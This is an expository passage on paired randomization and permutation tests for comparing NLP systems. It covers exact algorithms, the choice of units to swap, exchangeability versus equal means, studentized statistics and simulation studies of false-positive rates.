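An exact test doesn't have to go through the shuffles one at a time, because many of them give the same total. In the five-summary example, the first difference contributes +4 or −4. Adding the second, +2 or −2, gives four possible totals: 6, 2, −2 and −6. After four items there are 16 sign patterns but only 11 different totals, and after five, 32 patterns but only 12 totals. A program can therefore add the items one by one, storing each total with its probability, without listing every pattern. The number of patterns doubles with each item, but the number of totals grows only in proportion to the number of items.

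A convolution combines the distributions of two independent quantities into the distribution of their sum. Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2022) use the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm that speeds up large convolutions, in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics*. Their method splits the items into two halves, applies the same procedure to each half to find the distribution of its total, and convolves the two distributions. With $N$ items and score differences that span a range of $G$ whole numbers, the running time grows as $GN\log(GN)\log N$, compared with $GN^2$ for adding items one by one.

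Zmigrod and colleagues timed the method on simulated comparisons of part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on. They modelled the accuracy and sentence lengths on a real tagger and an English test set. For 10,000 sentences, the exact test took about a tenth of a second and was three times as fast as a random test with 5,000 shuffles and ten times as fast as one with 20,000.

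The method requires a gap that depends only on a sum of whole-number contributions from the items. The numbers of correct answers and correctly tagged words both meet this condition. Decimal scores also meet it once the researcher multiplies them by 100 or 1,000 and rounds them, but this increases $G$ and the running time.

The F-score depends on several sums. Zmigrod and colleagues extend the method to it by tracking four of them, two for each system, but the running time then grows roughly as $(GN)^4$, which is at least $10^{12}$ operations for 1,000 items. Tracking two sums would be enough, because a swap never changes the two systems' combined counts, so B's counts can be calculated from A's. Random shuffling is still simpler for F-score, and it is the only practical choice for BLEU, which depends on even more counts.

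### Precision and F-score in Yeh's example

Yeh used the test on the two methods for finding modifier relations from the previous section. Method I had the higher F-score and method II the higher precision. Both methods returned the same 19 correct and 5 spurious relations. Swapping a response that both methods gave changes nothing, which leaves 86 responses to shuffle:

| | Only method I returned it | Only method II returned it |
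|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28 | 6 |
| Spurious | 43 | 9 |

In each shuffle, Yeh randomly assigned each of the 86 responses to method I or method II and recomputed both metrics. Yeh tried every possible shuffle when there were 20 or fewer responses, and otherwise ran $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) random ones. In 14,794 shuffles, method I's lead in F-score was at least as large as the real one, so the one-sided p-value is at most 0.014. In 25,770 shuffles, method II's lead in precision was at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is at most 0.025. A second run of 1,048,576 shuffles gave similar results.

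Yeh also tested the shuffling method on recall, where a sign test (the coin-toss calculation) gives the exact p-value. There were 34 correct relations that only one of the two methods found, so the exact one-sided p-value is the chance of 28 or more heads in 34 tosses, or 0.000098. This should produce about 102 successes in 1,048,576 shuffles, and Yeh got 96. The 6% shortfall is within the typical error of 10% that the formula gives for such a small p-value.

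For precision, the chi-squared test gave a two-sided p-value between 0.10 and 0.20, while randomization gave one below 0.04. This is partly because the chi-squared test treats the 95 responses of method I and the 39 of method II as separate samples, although 24 responses appear in both. The chi-squared test implies a standard error of 0.095 for the gap in precision, so the observed gap of 0.146 is 1.5 standard errors. Across the shuffles, the standard deviation of the gap is only about 0.07, so the observed gap is 2.1 standard deviations. The spread is smaller because the shared responses stay in both sets in every shuffle and add no noise, and because shuffling gives each method about 67 responses instead of leaving one with only 39.

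*A Note on Approximate Randomization Test of F-measure* (Takamura, 2015) describes a shortcut for classification tasks where each system answers yes or no for every item. Items fall into eight cases, depending on the correct answer and the two systems' answers. Swapping the answers has no effect in the four cases where the systems agree. Within each of the other four, every swap has the same effect on the F-score. So instead of tossing a coin for each item, the program can draw the number of swaps in each of those four cases from a binomial distribution and compute the F-scores from the new counts. The inequality in Takamura's counting step needs to be reversed, because as printed it counts the shuffles with gaps no larger than the observed one, contrary to the accompanying text.

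The same idea makes an exact test possible in Yeh's example. The metrics depend only on how many of the 34 correct and 52 spurious responses go to method I, so there are only $35 \times 53 = 1{,}855$ combinations. Weighting each by its binomial probability gives exact one-sided p-values of 0.015 for F-score and 0.020 for precision. The F-score value is close to Yeh's 0.014, but the precision value differs from Yeh's 0.025 by far more than random error could explain.

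Yeh's two figures for precision are also inconsistent with each other. Swapping all 86 responses exactly reverses the gap, so the two-sided p-value must be twice the one-sided p-value. Twice 0.025 is not below 0.04. The exact two-sided value is 0.040, which supports Yeh's two-sided figure. The difference in precision is significant at the 5% level on any of these figures.

### What to swap

Yeh swapped single responses, which assumes that each response is independent of the others, even those in the same sentence. But if a system misparses a sentence, it may get several relations wrong at once.

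Suppose systems A and B are compared on five sentences with four responses each. A wins all four responses in four of the sentences, and B wins all four in the other, so the responses split 16 to 4. Swapping single responses gives a two-sided p-value of 0.012, because 20 fair coin flips rarely split so unevenly, but swapping whole sentences gives 0.375, because five flips often split at least as unevenly as 4 to 1. The correct p-value here is 0.375, since the data contain only five independent results. Real responses are less tightly linked, but Yeh's p-values may still be somewhat too small if the modifiers in a sentence tend to favour the same method.

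Riezler and Maxwell swap whole sentences between the two systems. Their program stores a tuple, a short list of counts, for each system's output on each sentence. For BLEU, the tuple contains the lengths of the translation and the reference, the number of word sequences of each length, and the number that match the reference. For an F-score based on grammatical relations, it contains the number of relations in the translation, in the reference and in both. The program swaps the tuples, adds up the counts for each shuffled system and computes the metric from the totals, without processing the text again.

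In the earlier example of people's names, system A found 1 name in the first sentence and 3 in the second, while B found 0 and 6, a gap of 0.20 in pooled F-score. Swapping the counts for the first sentence gives A 3 of the 10 names and B 7. Swapping only the second sentence's counts gives A 7 and B 3, and swapping both gives A 6 and B 4. All four patterns, including the original, have a gap of at least 0.20, so the p-value is 1.

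Once the program has stored the counts, it can use the same set of shuffles for several metrics. Riezler and Maxwell used 2,000 short sentences to compare a translation system with a version that re-ranked its candidate translations. One of their metrics was NIST, which is similar to BLEU but gives more weight to rare word sequences.

| Metric | Original system | With re-ranking | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
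| NIST | 6.43 | 6.58 | below 0.0001 |
| BLEU | 0.301 | 0.298 | 0.158 |
| F-score | 0.385 | 0.383 | 0.424 |

Re-ranking significantly improved the NIST score; the other two scores fell slightly, but not significantly. A significant result on one metric therefore doesn't replace a test on another, even when both metrics score the same outputs.

In general, the units to swap should be the smallest that a researcher can reasonably treat as independent. For BLEU, the unit can't be smaller than a sentence, because BLEU computes its counts from whole translations. In other tasks, the unit may have to be larger, such as all the questions about one passage.

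### From Fisher to current software

Ronald Fisher described the test in 1935, in *The Design of Experiments*, assuming that the researcher would go through every possible arrangement. Critics had objected that the t-test assumes a normal distribution. Smucker and colleagues recount that Fisher offered the new test as an "independent check on the more expeditious methods in common use", meaning the t-test. If the two p-values were close, a researcher could trust the quicker method. The test relies on exchangeability, which means that swapping labels leaves the probability of the data unchanged. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation* cites a 1937 paper by E. J. G. Pitman for this condition. Phipson and Smyth credit Meyer Dwass with first studying random samples of the arrangements, in 1957.

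The method reached NLP through Eric Noreen's 1989 textbook on computer-intensive tests and the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), which evaluated systems for extracting facts from text. The organisers adopted it for the third conference, which Chinchor, Lewis and Hirschman's *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems* (1993) analyses. Chinchor's *Statistical Significance of MUC-6 Results* describes the test used for the sixth conference, in 1995. The test swapped the systems' responses one whole message at a time, with 10,000 shuffles for each pair of systems. The official scoring program was slow, so a separate program recomputed the F-scores from stored counts, much as Riezler and Maxwell's program did ten years later.

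The MUC organisers also used the test to compare metrics. At the fifth conference, 13 systems took part in one English task, giving 78 pairs. Chinchor reports in *The Statistical Significance of the MUC-5 Results* that 55 of the pairs differed significantly at the 1% level on one error measure, but only 29 did on another. Chinchor attributed the gap to the second measure ignoring how much spurious information a system produced.

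SacreBLEU, a standard program for scoring machine translation, runs the same algorithm for BLEU and two other corpus-level metrics, with 10,000 shuffles by default. The smallest p-value in its documentation is 0.0001, which is consistent with the formula with the added 1. In one documented comparison, two systems differ by 0.1 points on BLEU (p = 0.81) and by 0.4 points on chrF, a metric that compares sequences of characters (p = 0.0385). The typical error of the second p-value is about 5%, or 0.002, so it is safely below 0.05. Repeating the test won't show this error unless the user changes the random seed, because SacreBLEU uses the same seed each time by default.

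*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library for comparing language models from a table of item scores. It flips the signs of the score differences, so it can compare means but not BLEU or a pooled F-score. With 12 items or fewer it tries all the sign patterns, at most 4,096, and with more it samples them at random. On the 100-question example, it would give a slightly random estimate of the exact 7.7%. The library also includes McNemar's test for right-or-wrong answers, which does the coin-toss calculation and gives the exact value when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

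## What each null hypothesis claims

The null hypothesis of the paired t-test is that the two systems have equal mean scores. The approximate randomization test has a stronger null hypothesis, which can be false even when the means are equal. Researchers usually conclude from a significant result on either test that one system has the higher mean score, but this conclusion fits the t-test better than the randomization test.

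### Equal means, symmetry and exchangeability

Let $a$ and $b$ be the scores of systems A and B on a random item from the population, and let $d = a - b$. The null hypothesis of the paired t-test is $\mathrm{E}[d] = 0$.

The null hypothesis of the randomization test is exchangeability, which means that the pair $(a, b)$ has the same distribution as $(b, a)$. For example, a score of 3 for A and 5 for B must be exactly as likely as 5 for A and 3 for B. When the test statistic is the mean, only the differences affect the result, so a weaker condition is enough: the distribution of $d$ must be symmetric about zero, so that A is as likely to win by any given margin as to lose by it. Gao and colleagues point out that the randomization test needs this stronger assumption but avoids the normal approximation.

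Exchangeability implies symmetry, and symmetry implies equal means, but neither implication holds in reverse. If B always scores 5 and A scores 4 or 6 with equal probability, the differences are symmetric although the systems are not exchangeable. If the scores (A, B) are equally likely to be (0, 1), (1, 2) or (2, 0), the two systems have equal means because each scores 0, 1 and 2 equally often, but the differences of −1, −1 and +2 are not symmetric. Urbano and colleagues made the null hypothesis true in their simulations by giving both systems the same distribution of scores. This is a stronger condition than equal means, but it doesn't guarantee symmetry.

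When answers are marked right or wrong, the differences between two systems' scores are symmetric about zero exactly when the systems have equal means. Each difference is −1, 0 or 1, so the mean difference is zero only if −1 and 1 are equally likely. The sign-flip test is therefore an exact test of equal accuracy on independent questions, even if the two systems are very different.

When the differences can take more values, sign flips can reject a true hypothesis of equal means too often. Dutz and Zhang (2025), in *Limitations of Randomization Tests in Finite Samples*, proved that no randomization test based on another transformation of the data can avoid this if the differences have more than four possible values or are continuous. They relate this result to a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage, which rules out useful tests of the mean when the data could follow almost any distribution.

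The t-test is no better in this respect. It is exact if the differences are normal with a mean of zero. Such differences are symmetric about zero, so the randomization test is exact for them too.

### Why every labelling is equally likely

Smucker and colleagues explain the randomization test with an imaginary "system N". On one search topic, their system A scored 0.499 and system B scored 0.577. If A and B are really the same system, then N produced both results, and someone merely labelled one of them A and the other B. The full argument is as follows:

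1. On any one item, swapping the two labels leaves the probability of the data unchanged.
2. The items are independent, so the same is true of swapping the labels on any combination of items.
3. Given the outputs, all $2^n$ ways of labelling them are therefore equally likely.
4. The real labelling is a random draw from these $2^n$, so the chance that its gap ranks among the largest 5% is at most 5%.

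The argument works for any metric and any number of items. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024), a review of these methods, credits the general theorem to Wassily Hoeffding (1952).

The second premise fails when items depend on one another, as in the previous section's example, where systems win or lose all the responses in a sentence together. Zmigrod and colleagues write that the test "makes no assumptions on the distribution of the data", but their derivation assumes the items are independent.

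### Can two different systems be exchangeable?

In Fisher's original examples, the first premise was true by design. Ritzwoller and colleagues recount the best known, in which a colleague claims to be able to tell whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. Fisher prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and presents them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so someone guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them correctly. In a matched-pair experiment, a coin toss decides which member of each pair receives the treatment. Because a random device chose the assignment, the experimenter knows that every assignment was equally likely.

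When two NLP systems are compared, both process every item, so there is no random assignment to make the labellings equally likely. They are equally likely only if the null hypothesis implies it, and two different systems are almost never exchangeable. One may write longer answers or fail on different kinds of question. Ritzwoller and colleagues quote John Tukey's remark that the effects of any A and B are "always different—in some decimal place".

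Rejecting the randomization test's null hypothesis doesn't by itself show which system is better, although a null hypothesis can be useful even if nobody believes it. If A's errors are rarer but larger than B's, the p-value could be small even though the means are equal. To draw a conclusion about means, a researcher needs to know how often the test rejects when two different systems have the same mean. That rate depends on how closely the score gaps produced by shuffling match the gaps that would arise across real test sets.

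### The two tests rank the shuffles alike

Flipping the sign of a difference does not change its square. The sum of squares $Q = \sum_i d_i^2$ is therefore the same in every shuffle. Since $(n-1)s_d^2 = Q - n\bar d^2$, the paired t statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n} = \frac{\sqrt{n(n-1)}\;\bar d}{\sqrt{Q - n\bar d^2}}$$

As $\bar d$ moves away from zero, the numerator of $t$ grows in magnitude and the denominator shrinks, so a shuffle with a larger mean difference always has a larger $t$. A randomization test therefore gives exactly the same p-value whether it uses the mean or $t$ as its test statistic.

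The tests differ only in that the randomization test compares the observed value with the values from the shuffles, while the t-test compares it with the t distribution. For the five summaries from the previous section, with differences of +4, +2, +1, +3 and −1, $Q$ is 31 and the formula reduces to $t = 2T/\sqrt{155 - T^2}$, where $T$ is the total of the differences.

| Size of total | Size of $t$ | Randomization p-value | t-test p-value |
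|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.77 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| 9 (observed) | 2.09 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Both p-values rise steadily as the total falls.

### Large test sets without symmetry

Sign-flipping still works for equal means on a large test set, even if the differences are not symmetric. Hold the observed differences fixed and give each one a random sign $\epsilon_i$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shuffled mean $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \epsilon_i d_i$ has an expected value of zero and a variance of

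$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i d_i^2 \approx \frac{\mathrm{E}[d^2]}{n}$$

Across real test sets, the variance of the observed mean is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n} = \frac{\mathrm{E}[d^2] - \mathrm{E}[d]^2}{n}$$

If the two systems have equal means, the expected per-item score difference $\mathrm{E}[d]$ is zero, and the mean difference has the same variance under shuffling as it does across samples. By the central limit theorem, both distributions of the mean difference approach a normal curve as the number of items $n$ grows, so the shuffles give the right threshold and the false-positive rate approaches 5%. This requires independent items and a finite variance, but the differences need not be symmetrically distributed.

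If the means differ, the shuffled means have slightly too much variance, because $\mathrm{E}[d]^2$ is no longer zero. The excess is usually small. In the 100-question example, where A leads by 8 points, the shuffled means have a standard deviation of 0.040, while the paired standard error is 0.039.

Ritzwoller and colleagues explain the result by noting that the shuffles depend only on the sizes of the differences, not their signs. The shuffled means therefore follow a symmetric distribution even when the real means are skewed. This mismatch can matter on a small test set, but it shrinks as $n$ grows. *Bootstrap and Randomization Tests of some Nonparametric Hypotheses* (Romano, 1989) showed that randomization tests and bootstrap tests, which resample the data with replacement, become equivalent in large samples under fairly general conditions. Of the two, only the randomization test can also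 be exact in small samples.

### A skewed example

Suppose system A scores 1 point less than system B on 90% of items and 9 points more on the other 10%. This might happen if B is slightly better at most translations but occasionally returns nothing. The mean difference is $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 9 = 0$, so the systems are equally good on average.

With 10 items, there is a $0.9^{10} = 35\%$ chance that the test set contains none of the items on which A wins. All ten differences are then −1. Only 2 of the 1,024 sign patterns give a total as large in absolute value as the observed one, so the randomization test gives $p = 0.002$. The t-test's estimated standard error is zero, so $t$ is infinite (some software will report an error instead). Either way, B appears to be better. Including the rare test sets in which A wins enough items to look significantly better, the false-positive rate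 is 34.9% for the randomization test and 35.0% for the t-test.

These are false positives only for the hypothesis of equal means. The systems are not exchangeable, so the randomization test correctly rejects its own null hypothesis. But a researcher who then reports that B has the higher mean is mistaken. B's mean can even be lower. If A wins on 11% of items instead of 10%, A is better by 0.1 points on average, yet all ten differences are still −1 in 31% of test sets.

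Adding items lowers the false-positive rate, which for both tests in the original example is about 12% with 50 items and 6.8% with 100. But no fixed number of items is enough for every distribution. If A loses by 1 point on 99% of items and wins by 99 points on the rest, a test set of 100 items has a 37% chance of containing only losses. Neither test can account for large differences that are absent from the data. This is most dangerous when a few rare items have a large effect on the true mean, and a researcher may need to know the task well to suspect that they do.

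### Equal F-scores with different precision and recall

The large-sample argument above applies to means. For an F-score, swapping can give the wrong spread however large the test set is.

Suppose that 1,000 sentences each contain one name to find and one decoy, a word that looks like a name. System A is eager and system B is cautious:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Names found, out of 1,000 | 800 | 500 |
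| Decoys returned, out of 1,000 | 800 | 125 |
| Precision | 50% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| F-score | 61.5% | 61.5% |

If these are the systems' long-run rates, the null hypothesis of equal F-scores is true, but the systems are not exchangeable. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* draws a similar distinction for a single classifier, between testing the F-score implied by one particular precision and recall and testing an F-score that many combinations of precision and recall could produce.

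After shuffling, each system has about 650 names and 462 decoys, which again gives an F-score of 61.5%. The shuffled gaps therefore centre on zero, as they should. To find their spread, write the F-score as $2C/(R+G)$, where $C$ is the number of correct answers, $R$ the number returned and $G$ the number of names to find. The denominator is about 2,600 for A and 1,625 for B. For each system, let $e_i = 2c_i - F(r_i + g_i)$ be sentence $i$'s contribution to the error in the F-score, where the small letters are the sentence's own counts. On a large test set, the real and shuffled gaps are approximately

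$$\text{real: } \sum_i \left(\frac{e_{A,i}}{2600} - \frac{e_{B,i}}{1625}\right), \qquad \text{shuffled: } \sum_i \epsilon_i\,\frac{e_{A,i} - e_{B,i}}{2112.5}$$

Shuffling gives both systems the average of their denominators. In this example, B has the smaller denominator and its score varies more from sentence to sentence, so shuffling understates the effect of chance on B's score.

If names and decoys are independent of one another and of the other system's answers, the real gap has a standard deviation of 1.59 points, while the shuffled gap has one of only 1.41. A nominal 5% test would then reject about 8% of the time. If B is a stricter version of A, so that A returns everything B does, the standard deviations are 1.25 and 1.04 points and the false-positive rate is about 10%. Adding sentences does not help, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate. With other systems, the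 test could instead be too cautious.

Yeh's comparison of precision has the same problem. Yeh's null hypothesis is that the two methods are "not really different", so any response could have come from either. Method I returned far more responses than method II, but shuffling makes the two counts roughly equal. If we instead keep each method's number of responses fixed and use the standard linear approximation for a ratio, the 14.6-point gap in precision has a standard error of about 7.6 points and a two-sided p-value of about 0.056. Shuffling gives 0.040, so the evidence against exchangeability is slightly stronger than the evidence against equal precision.

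Swapping outputs between two systems is more reliable for F-scores when the systems return similar numbers of answers. Otherwise, a researcher can divide the difference in F-score by an estimate of its standard error and recompute both in every shuffle. Statisticians call this *studentizing* the statistic and developed it for permutation tests on unpaired data.

### When each system has different items

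When the two systems process different items, as in the WMT human evaluations from 2020 to 2023, there are no pairs to swap. A permutation test instead pools all the scores and randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes. This test is exact if both systems' scores have the same distribution, but it may not be if only their means are equal.

Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, give the variances in large samples. For $n_A$ scores with variance $\sigma_A^2$ and $n_B$ scores with variance $\sigma_B^2$, their formulas amount to

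$$\text{real: } \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B}, \qquad \text{permuted: } \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_A}$$

The permutation test in effect divides each group's variance by the other group's size. The sum of these two terms is correct only if the groups have the same size or the same variance, a result that Chung and Romano credit to a 1990 paper by Romano.

Suppose A has 50 scores with a variance of 4 and B has 200 scores with a variance of 1. The difference in means has a real variance of 0.085 but a variance of only 0.04 under permutation, so a nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis of equal means about 18% of the time. If A has the 200 scores and B the 50, the rate falls to 0.4%, and the test will miss many real differences. In more extreme cases the false-positive rate can approach 100%. Ritzwoller and colleagues also warn that when the true difference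 is very small, nearly half of such a test's rejections would favour the wrong system.

The remedy is to use the studentized statistic

$$S = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

and recompute it, including both variances, in every shuffle. In large samples with equal means, both the real and the permuted values of $S$ follow a standard normal curve, so the mismatch disappears. The test also remains exact if the two distributions are identical. Chung and Romano credit the proof for means to Arnold Janssen and extend it to other statistics. Dividing by the pooled standard error of the ordinary two-sample t-test would not help, because that statistic ranks the shuffles in the same order as the difference in means.

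Ritzwoller and colleagues tried the ordinary and studentized permutation tests on American earnings data, after shifting men's and women's log earnings to make their means equal. In samples of 100 people, the ordinary test rejected too often when the group sizes were unequal in the unfavourable direction, while the studentized test's rejection rate stayed close to 5%.

A test that compares medians can reject too often even when the groups are the same size. In one of Chung and Romano's simulations, the scores came from two normal distributions with the same median but different spreads. With 401 scores in each group, a one-sided 5% test rejected 22.5% of the time without studentizing and 5.3% with it. Studentizing needs a lot of data to work. With groups of 13 and 21, the test rejected 15.2% of the time without it and 14.6% with it.

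A paired comparison of means doesn't need this correction. Each system always has $n$ scores, and studentizing would not change the p-value, because ranking the shuffles by the paired $t$ gives the same order as ranking them by the mean difference.

### Fixed items or a population of items

Smucker and colleagues prefer the randomization test partly because it does not require random sampling. The organisers of TREC choose search topics by hand, using criteria such as the estimated number of relevant documents. The t-test treats these topics as a random sample from a population, which they are not. The randomization test compares the observed result only with others that the same topics could have produced under the null hypothesis. Smucker and colleagues anticipate the objection that only random samples support conclusions about the wider world, and answer that researchers have long known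 to generalize cautiously, with the construction of the test collection in mind.

Urbano and colleagues argue instead that the hypotheses concern two systems' performance on a population of topics, because a field advances only if its new methods work on unseen topics. They therefore measured error rates by simulating new topics for the same systems, and they criticized an earlier study for simulating new system outputs on the same topics.

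Smucker and colleagues are right that hand-picked topics are not a random sample, but dropping the assumption of random sampling changes what a researcher can conclude from the test. If each of two systems always gives the same output for a given topic, nothing about their scores on 50 fixed topics is random, and the researcher can see which mean is higher without a test. The randomization test can still reject the hypothesis that the system labels are arbitrary, but the researcher already knew that the systems were different. To draw a conclusion about other topics, the researcher has to assume that the test topics resemble them, whichever test is used.

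When a language model's answers vary randomly, chance affects its score even on fixed questions. Suppose that model A has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of 50 others, and that model B has the opposite strengths. Both models have an expected accuracy of 70% on these 100 questions. If each answers every question once, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 5.8 points over repeated runs. Sign-flipping puts this standard deviation at about 7.1 points because it also treats the fixed differences in the models' strengths as noise, so a test at the 5% level would reject only about 2% of the time.

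If the 100 questions are instead a random sample from a population in which half the questions suit each model, the number of each kind varies from one test set to the next. The correct standard deviation is then 7.1 points, and the false-positive rate is close to 5%. The paired t-test behaves in almost the same way. In this example, both tests are well calibrated for the population that Urbano and colleagues have in mind, but too conservative for what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, the models' performance on a fixed set of questions.

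## Measured false-positive rates when items are independent

In theory, both tests give false positives at close to the chosen rate on large sets of independent items. This is hard to check because it requires many comparisons in which the null hypothesis is known to be true, and nobody can be certain that two real systems are equally good.

Some older studies of search systems split 50 topics in half and counted how often a test led to different conclusions on the two halves. Urbano and colleagues point out that such a disagreement isn't necessarily a false positive, and that a test could be wrong on both halves. Others, including Smucker and colleagues, compared each test's p-values with those of the randomization test, but this doesn't measure error rates either. Urbano and colleagues note that a test whose p-value was always one minus the randomization test's would constantly disagree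 with it but have the same false-positive rate.

To measure a test's false-positive rate, researchers have to simulate comparisons in which the null hypothesis is true. If they do this by making the two systems exchangeable, the randomization test is exact, and its measured rate can exceed 5% only through random error. Such a simulation is therefore informative only about the other tests.

A false-positive rate measured from few comparisons is imprecise. If the true rate is 5%, the standard error of the measured rate is almost 10 percentage points with five independent comparisons, 1.5 with 200, and 0.2 with 10,000.

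### Near-equivalent translation systems

Riezler and Maxwell tried to build real systems that were equally good. They started from a program that re-ranks candidate translations using a large set of features, many of which carry the same information. System 1 had no irrelevant features. They added slightly different numbers of features to systems 2 to 6, but each system selected the same number. The systems therefore used much the same information in slightly different forms. They compared system 1 with each of the others on 2,000 sentences, using the NIST metric.

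They ran the randomization test and the *bootstrap-shift test*, which works as follows:

1. Record the observed gap between the two systems.
2. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original items, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. Compute the gap on it.
3. Repeat step 2 many times and subtract the average of these gaps from each one, so that they centre on zero.
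4. Report the share of recentred gaps that are at least as far from zero as the observed gap.

The method assumes that the gaps would have the same distribution under the null hypothesis as in the resampled data, except centered on zero. The last column of the table lists the published bootstrap p-values doubled, for a reason given below.

| Systems | Gap in NIST score | Randomization p-value | Bootstrap p-value, as published | Bootstrap p-value, doubled |
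|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

The published bootstrap p-value was lower than the randomization p-value in every comparison. Riezler and Maxwell used a strict threshold of 0.015 to account for the number of comparisons. At that threshold, three of the bootstrap results were significant and none of the randomization results were. They concluded that the bootstrap was more prone to false positives.

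But the randomization test also gave p-values of 0.05 or less in four of the five comparisons. If the systems really were equal, this would happen about three times in 100,000 sets of five independent comparisons. These five were not independent, because they all included system 1. If system 1 happened to do unusually well or badly on these sentences, all five gaps would be large. Alternatively, system 1 might really have been slightly different, since it was the only one without irrelevant features. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it doesn't give an error rate for either test. It also provides no evidence about the t-test, which wasn't run and doesn't apply to a corpus-level metric like NIST.

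Graham and colleagues found that the published bootstrap procedure mistakenly takes the absolute value of each resampled gap before subtracting the average. Suppose the observed gap is 0.03 and the resampled gaps range from 0 to 0.06. After subtracting the average, they range from −0.03 to +0.03. A two-sided test should count the extremes at both ends, but the published procedure counts only the upper end, so it is in effect one-sided. Riezler and Maxwell were therefore comparing one-sided bootstrap p-values with two-sided randomization p-values.

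Doubling the bootstrap values removes nearly all the difference, leaving two of the five slightly higher than the randomization values and three slightly lower. Graham and colleagues could not tell whether the mistake was in the experiment or only in its description. But the published values are close to half the randomization values in every row, which is what a one-sided test would produce. Several later papers had cited the original result as evidence that the bootstrap is too optimistic.

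### Human judgments as a reference

Graham and colleagues then ran corrected, one-sided versions of both tests on 12 Spanish-to-English and 11 English-to-Spanish systems from the 2012 WMT translation competition. They also ran *paired bootstrap resampling*, a common method in machine translation that counts how often the leading system falls behind in resampled test sets. As a reference, they collected more than 140,000 human ratings of adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency. They tested each pair of systems for a significant difference in adequacy and used fluency to break ties.

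At the 5% level, the three tests gave the same conclusion for every pair of systems, with each of four metrics and in both translation directions. With BLEU, for example, all three agreed with the human reference on 53 of 66 Spanish–English pairs and 34 of 55 English–Spanish pairs. Even at the 0.1% level, the tests' numbers of correct conclusions differed by at most two.

The 13 and 21 disagreements with the human reference are not false positives in the usual sense, so the experiment doesn't measure the false-positive rate. BLEU may score one system higher when people prefer the other, however accurate the significance test is. Two systems may also differ in quality even if their human ratings don't differ significantly. The results do suggest that the choice between these three tests rarely matters on a translation test set of this kind.

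### New topics for simulated search systems

Urbano and colleagues made the null hypothesis true by simulation, using scores from TREC search systems:

1. Choose two real systems at random and take their scores on each topic.
2. Fit a probability distribution to each system's scores, and a *copula*, a function that describes how the two systems' scores rise and fall together.
3. Replace the second system's distribution with the first's, so that the means are equal, but keep the copula.
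4. Draw scores for 25, 50 or 100 new topics from this model, and run the tests.

The simulation was repeated 1,667,000 times for each metric and number of topics. Together with similar simulations of systems that really differed, this produced over 500 million p-values, so random error in the measured rates is negligible. The simulated systems behave like the TREC systems but are not exact copies of them.

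The table below shows the results with 50 topics. The last row gives the rate the bootstrap-shift test should have if the score differences were perfectly normal.

| Test | 5% level, two-sided | 5% level, one-sided | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Randomization test | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Bootstrap-shift test | 5.9% | 5.4% | up to 1.4% |
| Bootstrap-shift test, calculated for normal data | 5.8% | 5.5% | 1.4% (two-sided) |

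The calculated values are so close to the measured ones that they probably explain nearly all of the excess. When a program resamples $n$ items with replacement, the variance of the resampled mean is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{s_d^2}{n}$$

which is slightly smaller than the variance that the paired t-test uses. The bootstrap-shift test also compares the observed gap with a roughly normal curve, which lacks the heavier tails of the t distribution. Both effects make the threshold too low, and both fade as the number of items grows. For normal data, the expected false-positive rate is 6.7% with 25 items, 5.8% with 50 and 5.4% with 100. With 2,000 items, they would change a p-value of 0.03 by less than 0.001. So they can't explain the large differences between the published p-values in the translation experiment, whereas the one-sided procedure can.

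The simulation covered five metrics. Average precision (AP) is higher when a system ranks relevant documents near the top. P@10 is the share of the first ten results that are relevant, and reciprocal rank (RR) is one divided by the position of the first relevant result. The other two, nDCG@20 and ERR@20, score the first 20 results and give more weight to higher positions.

| Metric | Paired t-test | Randomization test |
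|---|---|---|
| AP | Very close to the nominal rate, even with 25 topics | Close, and closer with more topics |
| nDCG@20 | Almost exact | Much as for AP |
| ERR@20 | Almost exact, but too cautious at strict levels with few topics | Much as for AP |
| P@10 | Very close | Very close |
| RR | Close, but too cautious at strict levels with few topics | Almost exact |

The bootstrap-shift test gave too many false positives on small topic sets and improved as the number of topics grew. The t-test did well even though AP, nDCG@20 and ERR@20 have skewed distributions, P@10 takes only 11 values, and RR can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. This is good evidence that non-normal scores of these kinds do little harm to the t-test when there are 25 or more independent items.

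The evidence for the randomization test is weaker because the simulation made many of the pairs exchangeable. Ten of the twelve copula types that Urbano and colleagues considered are symmetric in their basic form, meaning that swapping the two systems leaves the copula unchanged. If two systems have the same score distribution and a symmetric copula, they are exchangeable, and the randomization test is exact for any metric.

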